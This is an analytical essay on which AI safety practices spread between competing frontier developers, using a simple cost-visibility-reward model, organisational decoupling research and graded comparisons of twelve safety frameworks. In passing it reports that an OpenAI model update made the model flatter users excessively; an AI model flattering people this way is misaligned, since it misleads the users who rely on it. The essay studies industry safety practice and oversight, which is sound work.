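# Which AI safety practices spread between competing developers and which do not

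## Safety practices, rival developers and the race-to-the-top claim

A few companies train the most capable AI models, or ones close to them. The best known of these frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, make models that are slightly less capable. Many of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run or modify them.

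AI developers compete for customers, investors and researchers, but they also copy some of each other's safety practices, meaning the things they do or refrain from doing to lower the risk from their models. Rivals adopted some practices within months of a developer introducing them, but have gone years without adopting others. Developers adopted most of these practices voluntarily, before governments began to write a few of them into law, so which ones they copied from each other has greatly affected how carefully the industry works.

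People who expect good safety practices to prevail describe a "race to the top", in which a competitive developer with such practices pushes rivals to match them. In a "race to the bottom", each developer weakens its practices because rivals have weaker ones.

### Six kinds of practice

A safety framework is a published policy that says which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) explained when it released the policy's third version that the original used if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards.

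Developers use capability tests to find out whether a model has reached such a threshold. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, Anthropic's chief executive says that company staff test each new model, and that the American and British AI safety institutes and other outside testers check whether it could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

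A misuse filter is a classifier that scans users' prompts and the model's answers and blocks dangerous content. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on such filters, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons.

Weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft. A developer might let only a few employees read the files and cap the rate at which data can leave the building. RAND, an American research institute, grades such protection from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which stops the most capable states. RAND describes SL5 as "currently not possible", a judgment Anthropic quotes.

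In a restricted release, a developer gives a model, or its riskiest functions, only to vetted users. For example, security firms might get a model's full hacking ability while everyone else gets a more limited version. A developer can also withhold a model from the public entirely. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes an early case. The company trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By Anthropic's own account, then, rivals' releases helped determine when it stopped withholding the model.

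The last kind is the pause, in which a developer stops training or release until safeguards are ready. A conditional pause is a promise to do so under stated conditions. Anthropic described an earlier version of its scaling policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but withdrew that commitment in 2026.

### Three things that "spread" can mean

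Whether a safety practice has spread depends on what "spread" means. Suppose one developer filters questions about biological weapons. A rival can announce that it will do the same, write into its safety framework that models above some threshold must have a filter, or run the filter on every query and through every route by which customers reach the model. People use "spread" for all three.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted written frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. Anthropic's claim about what companies do in practice is much more modest. It says that "some companies" have put in bioweapon classifiers similar to its own, but doesn't say how many.

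The steps can also be far apart in time. Anthropic wrote its policy in September 2023 and activated the stricter safeguards twenty months later, which was consistent with the policy because it required them only once the company's models neared the threshold. During such an interval, outsiders cannot tell a sincere policy from an empty one. Organisational researchers use the term decoupling for cases where a company adopts a policy on paper but does not change its daily practice. Outsiders can read announcements and policies but cannot see most of a company's conduct, so there is most evidence for the kinds of spread that reduce risk least.

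### The argument for a race to the top

The phrase "race to the top" does not appear in Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety*, though most of the ideas behind it do. Anthropic warned that rapid progress might "trigger competitive races" that lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems. It argued that serious safety research needs the largest models, so a safety-minded organisation has to build them. It planned "externally legible commitments" to go past certain capability levels only if safety standards could be met, and it hoped to "find and propagate" safe training methods. The essay does not explain how these methods would spread. Matuschak criticised this omission in *Anthropic*, a page of public notes on the essay, asking whether other labs would pay any attention to published safety work and, if so, why.

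In the 2024 interview, Amodei defined the race to the top as "trying to push the other players to do the right thing" by example. His main example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Anthropic set up an early interpretability team and published its results, although the work had no commercial use for three or four years. The field attracted recruits, and Amodei would tell new hires to let the companies they had turned down know why. Soon, he said, those companies had interpretability teams too. He thought some rivals were inspired and others were afraid of the comparison, since "no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor."

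In a race to the top, a developer adopts a practice and gains an advantage from it. Rivals notice and copy the practice to catch up. The first developer then has to find a new practice to stand out, and the cycle starts again from a higher level. Amodei saw the same cycle in model behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, and OpenAI later published its own document defining how its models should behave. He welcomed the loss of the advantage in both cases, arguing that it does not matter who wins so long as everyone copies everyone else's good practices.

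In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation, Anthropic's co-founders named three ways a developer can gain from its safety practices: through regulation, through where people want to work, and through "even, sometimes, the views of customers". Reputation is a fourth, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

The argument that customers reward safety rests on reports from the seller. An Anthropic co-founder said that buyers often say "We're going with Claude because we know it's safer." That may well be true, but the same speaker explained that these buyers want models that do not make things up and that outsiders cannot easily trick into misbehaving. A bank has good reason to pay for those qualities, but much less reason to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service copying the model's weights.

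Recruits are a better-informed audience. Amodei thinks researchers "look at substance", and they can ask awkward questions in an interview. He also described pressure from current employees, saying that when Anthropic published its scaling policy, employees at other companies pushed harder for a similar one.

Regulation differs from the other channels because a law also binds companies that would not have copied a competitor voluntarily. Anthropic hoped from the start that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform legislation, and it now points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, all of which call for developers to publish frameworks. If a law is modeled on a voluntary practice, the proponents can fairly claim some influence. But companies that adopt the practice afterward are complying with the law, so their adoption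 is little evidence of what competition can do.

Reputation probably explains the speed of the early copying. Anthropic's co-founders recalled that the three most prominent AI companies all had frameworks within a few months, and that rivals "cloned almost immediately" Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for severe security dangers in its models.

The co-founders attached a condition to the race-to-the-top claim, saying that others have a reason to follow if a developer can "do well on safety without sacrificing competitiveness", and they spoke of finding "win-wins". Read literally, that argument applies to practices that barely reduce a developer's competitiveness or that improve it. It doesn't cover practices that work well but still leave the developer worse off. Amodei also does not say that example alone will be enough. In the interview he gave a role to "surgical regulation"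 as well, and Fortune (2025) reported that he was still pairing the two in 2025.

The strategy also speeds up AI development, because a developer that hopes to lead by example must keep building more capable models. Rivals don't copy a company that has fallen behind. Anthropic called this a balancing act in 2023. In *Two Anthropics*, a personal blog post from 2026, Dubach describes the company as valued at $380 billion and among the most aggressive at scaling up models. Any benefit from the practices that rivals copy has to be weighed against the extra speed.

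### Adler's adoption problem

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024. When he publicly announced his departure, he called the race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He worried that even if one developer acts responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. In April 2025, he published a post titled "Don't rely on a 'race to the top'" in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI* (Adler, 2025).

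He grants that companies respond when customers complain about unreliable models. That same month, users found that an update had made one of OpenAI's models flatter them excessively, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised fixes. Once one company solves a problem like this, its competitors have to solve it quickly too.

But Adler argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. All the relevant developers have to adopt safe enough practices, and competition doesn't guarantee that they will. He calls this the adoption problem. His example is the spread of safety frameworks, the favourite success of the race-to-the-top claim's proponents. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, which he considers slow for a race.

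AI models can improve a lot during a lag of 17 months. In the 2024 interview, Amodei noted that the best models had gone from solving about 3% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, to about 50% in ten months. Meta had no framework during those ten months.

The deeper part of the objection is that, for some dangers, protection depends on the least careful developer with a capable enough model. A race to the top raises the practices of the developers who join it, and perhaps the industry's average. But if ten developers block questions about making a pathogen and an eleventh with an equally capable model does not, a person who wants the answer will use the eleventh. The race may put little pressure on that developer, which may have customers and employees who do not care about safety and little reputation to lose. Adler therefore wants the race paired with minimum practices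 that apply to everyone, which he calls lifting up the floor. He notes that Anthropic has not, to his knowledge, claimed that the race is enough. He mainly disagrees with people who conclude from the slogan that nothing more is needed.

A respected company's example can also lead other developers to weaken their safety practices. When Anthropic loosened its policy in 2026, GovAI's analysts hoped that others would adopt the public risk reports introduced with the change, but worried that others would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

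### The claim to be tested

Together, the optimists' condition and Adler's objection suggest that safety practices are likely to spread between companies if they are cheap, visible to outsiders and rewarded, and to stall if they are expensive, hidden or a threat to revenue. The table gives rough ratings for the six practices, based on what each involves and not on who has adopted it.

| Practice | Cost to the developer | What outsiders can see | Who rewards it |
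|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Staff time | The whole text | Press, regulators, recruits |
| Capability test | Staff and computing time, some delay | Results, if the developer publishes them | Regulators, researchers |
| Misuse filter | Computing on every query, some harmless requests refused | Anyone can probe it | Business customers, up to a point |
| Weight security | Slower research, expensive equipment | Very little | Almost nobody, until a theft |
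| Restricted release | Lost sales | The restriction itself | Some praise, while rivals take the customers |
| Pause | Lost revenue and lost position | Only what the developer announces | Few, and rivals gain |

The practices in the bottom half of the table matter most for preventing catastrophe. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so weak security undoes much of the benefit of the practices higher in the table. Restricted release and pauses are the remaining options when nobody has a good enough safeguard for a model. Anthropic came close to conceding the pattern in 2026. It wrote that it had managed the 2025 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", but that the stronger ones it had once planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action.

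The three factors do not always vary together, which makes the claim easier to test. Restricted release is expensive and quite visible, while weight security is invisible at every level and gets much more expensive from one level to the next. If restricted release spreads and weight security does not, visibility probably matters more than cost.

The claim would be weaker if several developers adopted a burdensome, hidden practice without a law requiring it and then kept it, or if rivals ignored an easy, visible and praised practice. The strongest evidence against it would be a developer giving up revenue for safety and rivals following at a loss to themselves. A company that pauses after its own accident is weaker evidence, since it shows that burdensome practices occur but not that they spread. Because "reward" can be defined broadly, anyone who infers a reward from adoption itself can make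 the claim fit every outcome.

Dubach points out that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic led the others to raise their standards, because shared regulatory pressure could also have made the frameworks similar. The timing somewhat weakens that explanation for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first two companies to follow Anthropic. Both published their frameworks well before the California and New York laws existed, although political pressure can begin long before a law is passed.

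Some of the companies that published similar schemes after Anthropic may have been copying Paul Christiano, a safety researcher outside the company. By the co-founders' account, he and Amodei first discussed the idea in late 2022, as a single cap on scaling and then as a series of rising thresholds. They decided that a third party should design it, because other companies "are less likely to adopt" a competitor's scheme. Christiano announced the concept, and Anthropic published its version within a month or two.

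## When a developer gains by copying a rival's safety practice

A developer that cares only about its own business will still copy a rival's safety practice if copying pays. Whether it pays depends on cost, visibility and reward, and also on what the other developers do. One inequality can hold all of these. A developer adopts a practice when

vR + A > C + D

Here v is the chance, between 0 and 1, that outsiders can tell whether the developer follows the practice. R is the reward, in contracts, recruits or goodwill from regulators, if they can tell. A is the value of the losses the developer avoids for itself, such as the theft of a model. C is the direct cost in staff, equipment, computing and delay. D is the business lost to rivals that do not adopt the practice.

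This is an illustration, not an established model. The numbers below are in arbitrary units and were chosen to show how the terms interact. The costs that real developers report are much less tidy.

### Four cases

Publishing a safety framework is the easy case. Anyone can read the document, so v is 1. Suppose the reward is 20, the cost is 2, and the developer neither avoids any losses nor loses any business. The reward exceeds the cost, so frameworks spread. They would still spread if the reward fell by four fifths, to 4.

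Logging internal model use means keeping records of what a company's own staff and automated agents do with its models, including unreleased ones. Suppose the reward is 30, the cost is 10, and the logs save the company 4 by catching an occasional rogue employee. Customers never notice the logging, so D is 0. If outsiders have only a 10% chance of telling whether the logs exist, the developer expects to gain 3 + 4 = 7, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't keep logs. If an auditor raises that chance to 80%, the developer expects to gain 28 and goes ahead. Logging is worthwhile once the chance exceeds 20%, so a little outside checking would be enough.

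Strict security for model weights has a reward of 40 and avoids losses of 15, but it costs 40 and slows the developer enough to lose another 30 to rivals (D). When outsiders can barely check the security (v = 0.1), the developer would gain 19 at a total cost of 70, so it declines. At v = 0.9 the gain rises to 51, which is still too little. The developer comes out ahead only if outsiders can check the security and every rival adopts it too. D then falls to 0, and the developer gains 51 at a cost of 40.

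For a pause, suppose v is 0.9, which assumes that the developer announces the pause and lets somebody verify it. The reward is 50 and the avoided losses are 10, so the developer gains 0.9 × 50 + 10 = 55. The direct cost is 20 and rivals that don't pause take business worth 200, so it loses 220. If all the rivals pause too, it still gains 55 but loses only 20.

| Practice | v | Do rivals adopt? | vR + A | C + D | Worth adopting? |
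|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | 1 | Makes no difference | 20 | 2 | Yes |
| Internal logging | 0.1 | Makes no difference | 7 | 10 | No |
| Internal logging | 0.8 | Makes no difference | 28 | 10 | Yes |
| Strict security | 0.1 | No | 19 | 70 | No |
| Strict security | 0.9 | No | 51 | 70 | No |
| Strict security | 0.1 | Yes | 19 | 40 | No |
| Strict security | 0.9 | Yes | 51 | 40 | Yes |
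| Pause | 0.9 | No | 55 | 220 | No |
| Pause | 0.9 | Yes | 55 | 20 | Yes |

Perfect visibility can raise the left side of the inequality only to R + A. This is 34 for logging, which exceeds the cost of 10. It is 55 for strict security and 60 for a pause, which are below their costs of 70 and 220. Making a hidden practice visible can therefore make it worth copying if it is cheap, but a practice that loses a developer a lot of business to rivals also needs a rule that binds those rivals.

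How many rivals must follow depends on how D divides among them. If three rivals would each take 10 from a developer with strict security, it can tolerate one holdout (51 against 50) but not two. If four rivals would each take 50 from a developer that pauses, one holdout is enough to stop it from pausing. Customers may also all move to the same holdout, so that D barely falls until the last rival adopts the practice. Adler's adoption problem has the same structure, except that he worries about the danger from the last holdout, while a competitor worries about losing sales to it.

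### What outsiders notice

The American sociologist Everett Rogers studied how farmers took up new methods and built a general theory of how innovations spread from that work. *Realistic Evaluation of the Integrated Electronic Diagnosis Approach*, a study of a medical tool in Burkina Faso, lists the theory's five attributes of an innovation: its advantage over what it replaces, its compatibility with how the adopter already works, its complexity, whether people can try it on a small scale first, and its observability, or how easily others can see its results.

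Most of these map onto the inequality fairly easily. Relative advantage is the balance of the two sides, and complexity or poor compatibility raises C. Observability is close to v, but it concerns what potential adopters can see, such as a farmer who sees that a neighbour's new seed works. In the inequality, v is about whether customers, recruits and regulators can see that a developer does what it claims. With weight security, rivals can't see whether it has stopped any thefts, and customers can't see whether the company enforces it.

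Safety practices also belong to a class of innovations that Rogers found slow to spread, those that require action now to avoid an unwanted condition later. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002) attributes their slow spread partly to the delay before the adopter gets any reward. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) includes burglar alarms and flood insurance among its examples. Similarly, a company that secures its model weights well gets no signal when a theft doesn't happen.

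This makes A a guess. An avoided loss of 15 might be a 5% chance of losing 300. An executive who puts the chance at 1% will enter 3 instead, and a year without the loss will not correct the mistake. *Fitting Health Financing Reforms to Context*, which applies Rogers' theory to a slow reform in Uganda's health system, argues more generally that perceived advantage speeds adoption whatever objective measures show. All five terms are therefore the decision-maker's beliefs.

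Visibility also affects how a company divides its effort among safety practices. The standard economic account comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, and an employer who can measure some of those tasks better than others. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus tied to noisy signals of the results. In the main version of the model, the worker's burden depends only on total effort, however it is split among the tasks. When the employer raises the bonus on one task, the worker therefore moves effort there from the others.

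Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is paying teachers based on test scores. Critics argue that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and spoken expression, which the test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right even if the test measures basic skills well. The harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the bonus should be for other activities that compete for the worker's time, and sometimes the best contract is a flat wage. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a statewide test to raise her own rating.

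A developer is in a similar position to the worker, but its rewards come from the press, customers and regulators. They reward published policies and test reports because they can read them. An engineer who spends a month preparing test results for publication does not spend that month restricting access to the weights. When outsiders increase the reward for visible practices, they can make hidden ones harder to carry out, because both need the same few specialists, and this could leave the company less secure. The inequality leaves out this effect because it treats each practice separately.

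The analogy is imperfect. A developer can hire more people, which eases the competition between tasks, although perhaps not quickly when few people have the skills. And no single employer sets the rewards, so nobody can offer the flat wage. The paper's other remedies transfer better. One is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, which for a developer might mean a security team with its own budget and no duty to publish. Another is to use constraints instead of bonuses when performance is hard to judge. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes his work as moving from narrow models of performance pay to ones in which firms rely heavily on non-financial instruments.

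### Policies that stay on paper

A developer can also announce a practice, collect the reward and not carry the practice out, which the four cases do not cover. Sociologists have studied this since Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt departments, programmes and procedures because society expects them to, whether or not these help with the work. Conforming brings legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival. But the expected procedures often conflict with working efficiently, so organisations decouple their formal structure from their daily activity.

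Decoupling of policy from practice survives because organisations avoid measuring results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates. They expect firms in an industry to look alike on paper and differ a good deal in practice, so developers with similar safety frameworks may behave quite differently. They don't regard this as fraud, since employees often believe in the policy and work informally to make things turn out well. They also think decoupling is harder where outsiders can inspect the product. Customers and governments can examine a car, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. An AI model is a mixed case, since anyone can test its answers but almost nobody outside the company can examine how the company stores it.

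The logging example shows when a company would publish a policy without following it. Suppose outsiders believe any published logging policy unless they catch the company ignoring it, and writing the policy costs 1. A company that writes the policy and keeps the logs gets 30 + 4 − 10 − 1 = 23. If v is 0.1, a company that only writes the policy has a 90% chance of keeping the reward, so it expects 27 − 1 = 26 and does better without the logs. If v is 0.8, it expects only 5 without the logs and does much better by keeping them. The difference between keeping the logs and only writing the policy is vR + A − C, so when D is 0, the original inequality also shows whether a company would follow its policy or only publish it. This assumes that a company caught ignoring its policy loses only the reward. A fine or a scandal would make keeping the logs more attractive.

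The v = 1 in the framework case therefore applies only to the published document, which everyone can see. The developer's conduct has its own v, which can be far lower.

The best measurements of decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out, come from studies of executive pay. Many large American companies adopted long-term incentive plans that were supposed to tie the chief executive's pay to shareholders' interests. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) followed 570 of these companies over two decades and found that a substantial number made little or no use of their plans. Early adopters were more likely to use them, while later adopters may have adopted them to gain legitimacy. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) reports that 54% of the plans never led to a grant of shares.

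Investors rewarded the empty plans anyway. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), which used data on more than 400 corporations, found that symbolic adoption could produce a significant rise in the share price and also deter more substantive reforms. The researchers learned about share grants from proxy statements, which companies send to their shareholders, so investors could see the facts and still did not act on them. For v to be high, somebody has to check, and the people who give out rewards have to care about what that person finds.

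The 2001 study looked at plans to buy back a company's own shares. These resemble safety frameworks in one respect, since a plan states how many shares the company may buy but not exactly when. The 412 companies in the sample adopted 544 such plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In an average year they bought only about 9% of the shares still available under a plan. Some of that shortfall is legitimate, because a plan can run for years, but companies bought less of what they had announced when the chief executive was powerful relative to the board. They also bought less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left plans unfulfilled, even if those plans concerned executive pay and not buybacks. Westphal and Zajac conclude that companies learn from each other to decouple what they do from what they announce.

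Counting frameworks may overstate a race to the top, because companies can copy both a policy and the habit of ignoring it through the same contacts. If AI developers behaved like these corporations, those that published frameworks later would follow them less closely. This is only a prediction, and AI developers may differ because a few specialist researchers read their frameworks far more closely than shareholders read proxy statements. However, reading a framework closely doesn't reveal much about what happens inside the company.

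### What a common rule has to do

Competition makes D positive, so a practice looks more burdensome to a single developer than it would be if everyone adopted it. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) describes this as a distortion of the ratio of costs to benefits. He quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who call the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it would gain by defecting. In formal models of such races, D can also depend on how far ahead a developer is.

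Setting D to 0 shows that joint adoption can benefit developers, but not that it will last. Once everyone has paused, each developer is ahead by 55 − 20 = 35. A developer that quietly resumes training gives up that gain but wins business from all the others. If a lone pauser stands to lose 200, a lone defector could plausibly gain much more than 35. For strict security, the gain from joint adoption is only 11. An agreement therefore needs someone to detect and punish defection, which again requires the practice to be visible.

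The reward may also shrink when every developer adopts the practice. A company gets little credit for doing what all its competitors do, although it may get plenty of blame for stopping. In the security case, with D at 0 and v at 0.9, a developer no longer gains from the practice once R falls below about 28. The pause remains worthwhile until R falls to about 11.

Developers who wanted to agree on a rule would also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Felstead includes an agreed pause among the useful forms of collaboration, but an agreement to stop training looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output, one of the antitrust concerns he examines. He argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter cooperation, and notes that Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on what the law permits. A government can avoid the problem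 by imposing the rule itself. Felstead says the European Union's AI Act does some of this by requiring testing and reporting for the most capable models.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality leaves out harm to the public, because A covers only the developer's own losses. If thieves used a stolen model to kill thousands of people, the developer would count only the damage to its business, its legal bills and any other losses of its own. Society as a whole would bear the public harm too, but it would lose little from D, which is mostly a transfer from one company to another. If all developers adopted strict security, at a cost of 40 each, society would benefit once the practice spared the public more than 25 units of harm per developer, on top of the 15 that each company saves. A developer acting alone would refuse even if the practice spared the public 25,000 units. Liability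 law can narrow the gap between the developer's interest and society's by moving some of the public's losses into A.

Founders may care about the public's losses even if no law requires it. Leaders of several of these companies speak of catastrophe as a real possibility, and OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI first. A company that kept such a promise would be ignoring D. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 is better evidence because the company actually did it, though the delay ended when the gap with rivals' models narrowed. The founders' concern adds an extra term to the left side. That term must exceed 19 to tip the strict security case at v = 0.9. Tipping a lone pause takes more than 165, which few investors would tolerate for long. The same beliefs can also have the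 opposite effect, since a founder who thinks rivals are reckless may see falling behind as a danger to the public and count D twice.

Staff pressure weakens the part of the claim about hidden practices. Employees can often tell whether the company keeps the logs it promised to keep, and some will leave if it doesn't. Suppose a third of the reward for logging comes from staff, who have a 90% chance of knowing the truth, while outsiders still have a 10% chance. The left side rises from 7 to 15, and the company adopts logging without any auditor. A hidden practice can therefore spread if the people who can see it are hard to replace. Staff pressure works less well for practices with a large D, because employees who own shares lose money along with the company. It may also work poorly for strict security, which makes employees' jobs slower and more irritating.

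The cost of a practice can also fall, because the first company to adopt it has to invent the tools and make the mistakes. Later ones can read about that work, hire people who did it or buy a finished product. If the direct cost of strict security fell from 40 to 20, a developer with v = 0.9 would compare 51 with 50 and adopt it even though its rivals did not. So a practice that fails to spread today might spread later without a common rule, and the claim that expensive practices stall should include a date. Learning helps most where a company can start small, as Rogers' attribute of testability suggests. A developer can try a new filter on 1% of its traffic and fix what goes wrong. A pause is much harder to try on a small scale, and even if its direct cost fell to zero, the developer would still compare 55 with 200.

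## Practices that spread: published frameworks, model reports and testing

One would expect safety frameworks to be among the first practices that rivals copy, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. The table shows the adoption of frameworks and four other practices. Its second column names the earliest prominent adopter, which may not be the first, because some developers tested models or filtered answers before writing about it.

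| Practice | Early adopter | Followers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta, February 2025; xAI, February 2025 (draft) and August 2025 (fuller version); seven others by December 2025 | 3 months; 8; 17; 17 and 23; at most 27 |
| System card (a report on one model's abilities, risks and safeguards) | OpenAI, March 2023, for GPT-4 | Anthropic, July 2023; Google, by December 2023; xAI had none for Grok 4 at its release in July 2025 | 4 months; at most 9; at least 28 |
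| Dangerous-capability tests | OpenAI and Anthropic, by March 2023 | Nine of the twelve frameworks set out when to test | Hard to date |
| Misuse filters for biology | Anthropic, May 2025 | "Some companies" by February 2026, according to Anthropic | At most 9 months |
| Testing a rival's models | OpenAI and Anthropic together, June and July 2025 | No third developer took part | None |

Adoption lags vary a lot between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic copied each other within months, while xAI took almost two years to publish a full framework. Adler's adoption problem concerns developers like xAI, which build very capable models but adopt safety practices late.

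The framework dates are firm because each company published its framework online. The evidence on biology filters is much weaker. San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all warned of dangerous capabilities and said they were responding, but this doesn't establish which products use which filters. Filters also have running costs, unlike a published document.

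Developers continued to copy each other quickly in 2026. In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but the commentator Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of Altman's promise.

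### What the frameworks share

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists nine elements and counts how many frameworks contain each. All twelve describe safeguards for models in public use, some form of accountability and a process for updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Capability thresholds, conditions for halting a release and a schedule for testing each appear in nine. Eight include conditions for halting development. Only seven promise to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and a test that doesn't do this can make a dangerous model look safe.

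The thresholds are often similar. Anthropic's threshold for weapons covers a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. OpenAI's covers a model that could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Magic, a small coding company, sets its threshold at a model with which a non-expert could make a pandemic agent. The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

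But a company can publish a framework without addressing most of those dangers. Cohere's document concentrates on malicious software, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Cohere excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers research on them immature. It counts as one of the twelve adopters, so the total somewhat overstates how far Anthropic's original idea has spread.

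### How strong the commitments are

METR's counts don't distinguish vague promises from firm ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the AI safety organisation SaferAI graded the strength of the promises. They based 65 weighted criteria on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each of the twelve companies from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. Two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

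The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers finding and describing dangers. Risk analysis covers deciding how much risk is acceptable and which test results should trigger which safeguards. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
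| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
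| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of all peers | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 55 | 33 | 22 | 31 | 36 |

The "best of all peers" row combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the strongest version of every commitment in its rivals' frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. So companies adopted the practice of publishing a framework without adopting their rivals' strongest commitments.

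The gap is widest in governance, where Stelling and colleagues suspect that developers have not adopted existing practices, such as the risk committees, risk officers and internal audits that banks and nuclear operators have long used. Good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet, which would explain why even the best peers score only 39%.

Individual companies have some of the governance measures. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a dedicated risk committee and promises yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework. OpenAI has a standing safety advisory group. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy and lets staff report breaches anonymously. Yet the median score is zero for both a risk committee and an executive risk officer.

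These measures count somewhat against the claim that easy, visible practices spread. A risk committee takes up a few senior people's time, and anyone can see whether the framework provides for one. Perhaps the measures haven't spread more widely because nobody rewards a company for its internal audits. Or perhaps companies don't want to lose discretion, since a committee with any power can delay a release. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, a promise that has no drawback for a company until a finding is embarrassing. I find the second explanation more convincing, but both are easy to come up with after the fact.

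METR's counts and SaferAI's grades give very different pictures of the same frameworks. METR found accountability measures in all twelve, but SaferAI gave seven companies zero for internal audit. METR found conditions for halting development in eight, but SaferAI gave no company more than 50% for its commitment to halt, and many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider". METR counts xAI among the eleven companies that cover weight security, but SaferAI gave xAI a zero because it states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards".

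Some parts of the frameworks are weak at every company. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and no company scored above 10%. No company set a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is not one of the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Smaller companies may have better ideas, or they may find ambitious promises easy to make because their models are unlikely to become capable enough for the promises to apply.

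Two frameworks also became vaguer while the researchers were studying them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers check its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" show them unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly explained the changes.

By mid-2026 there was some movement the other way. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Meta with publishing more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats, but still asked it to make its thresholds measurable. The index's grades cover safety practice more broadly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral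 failed.

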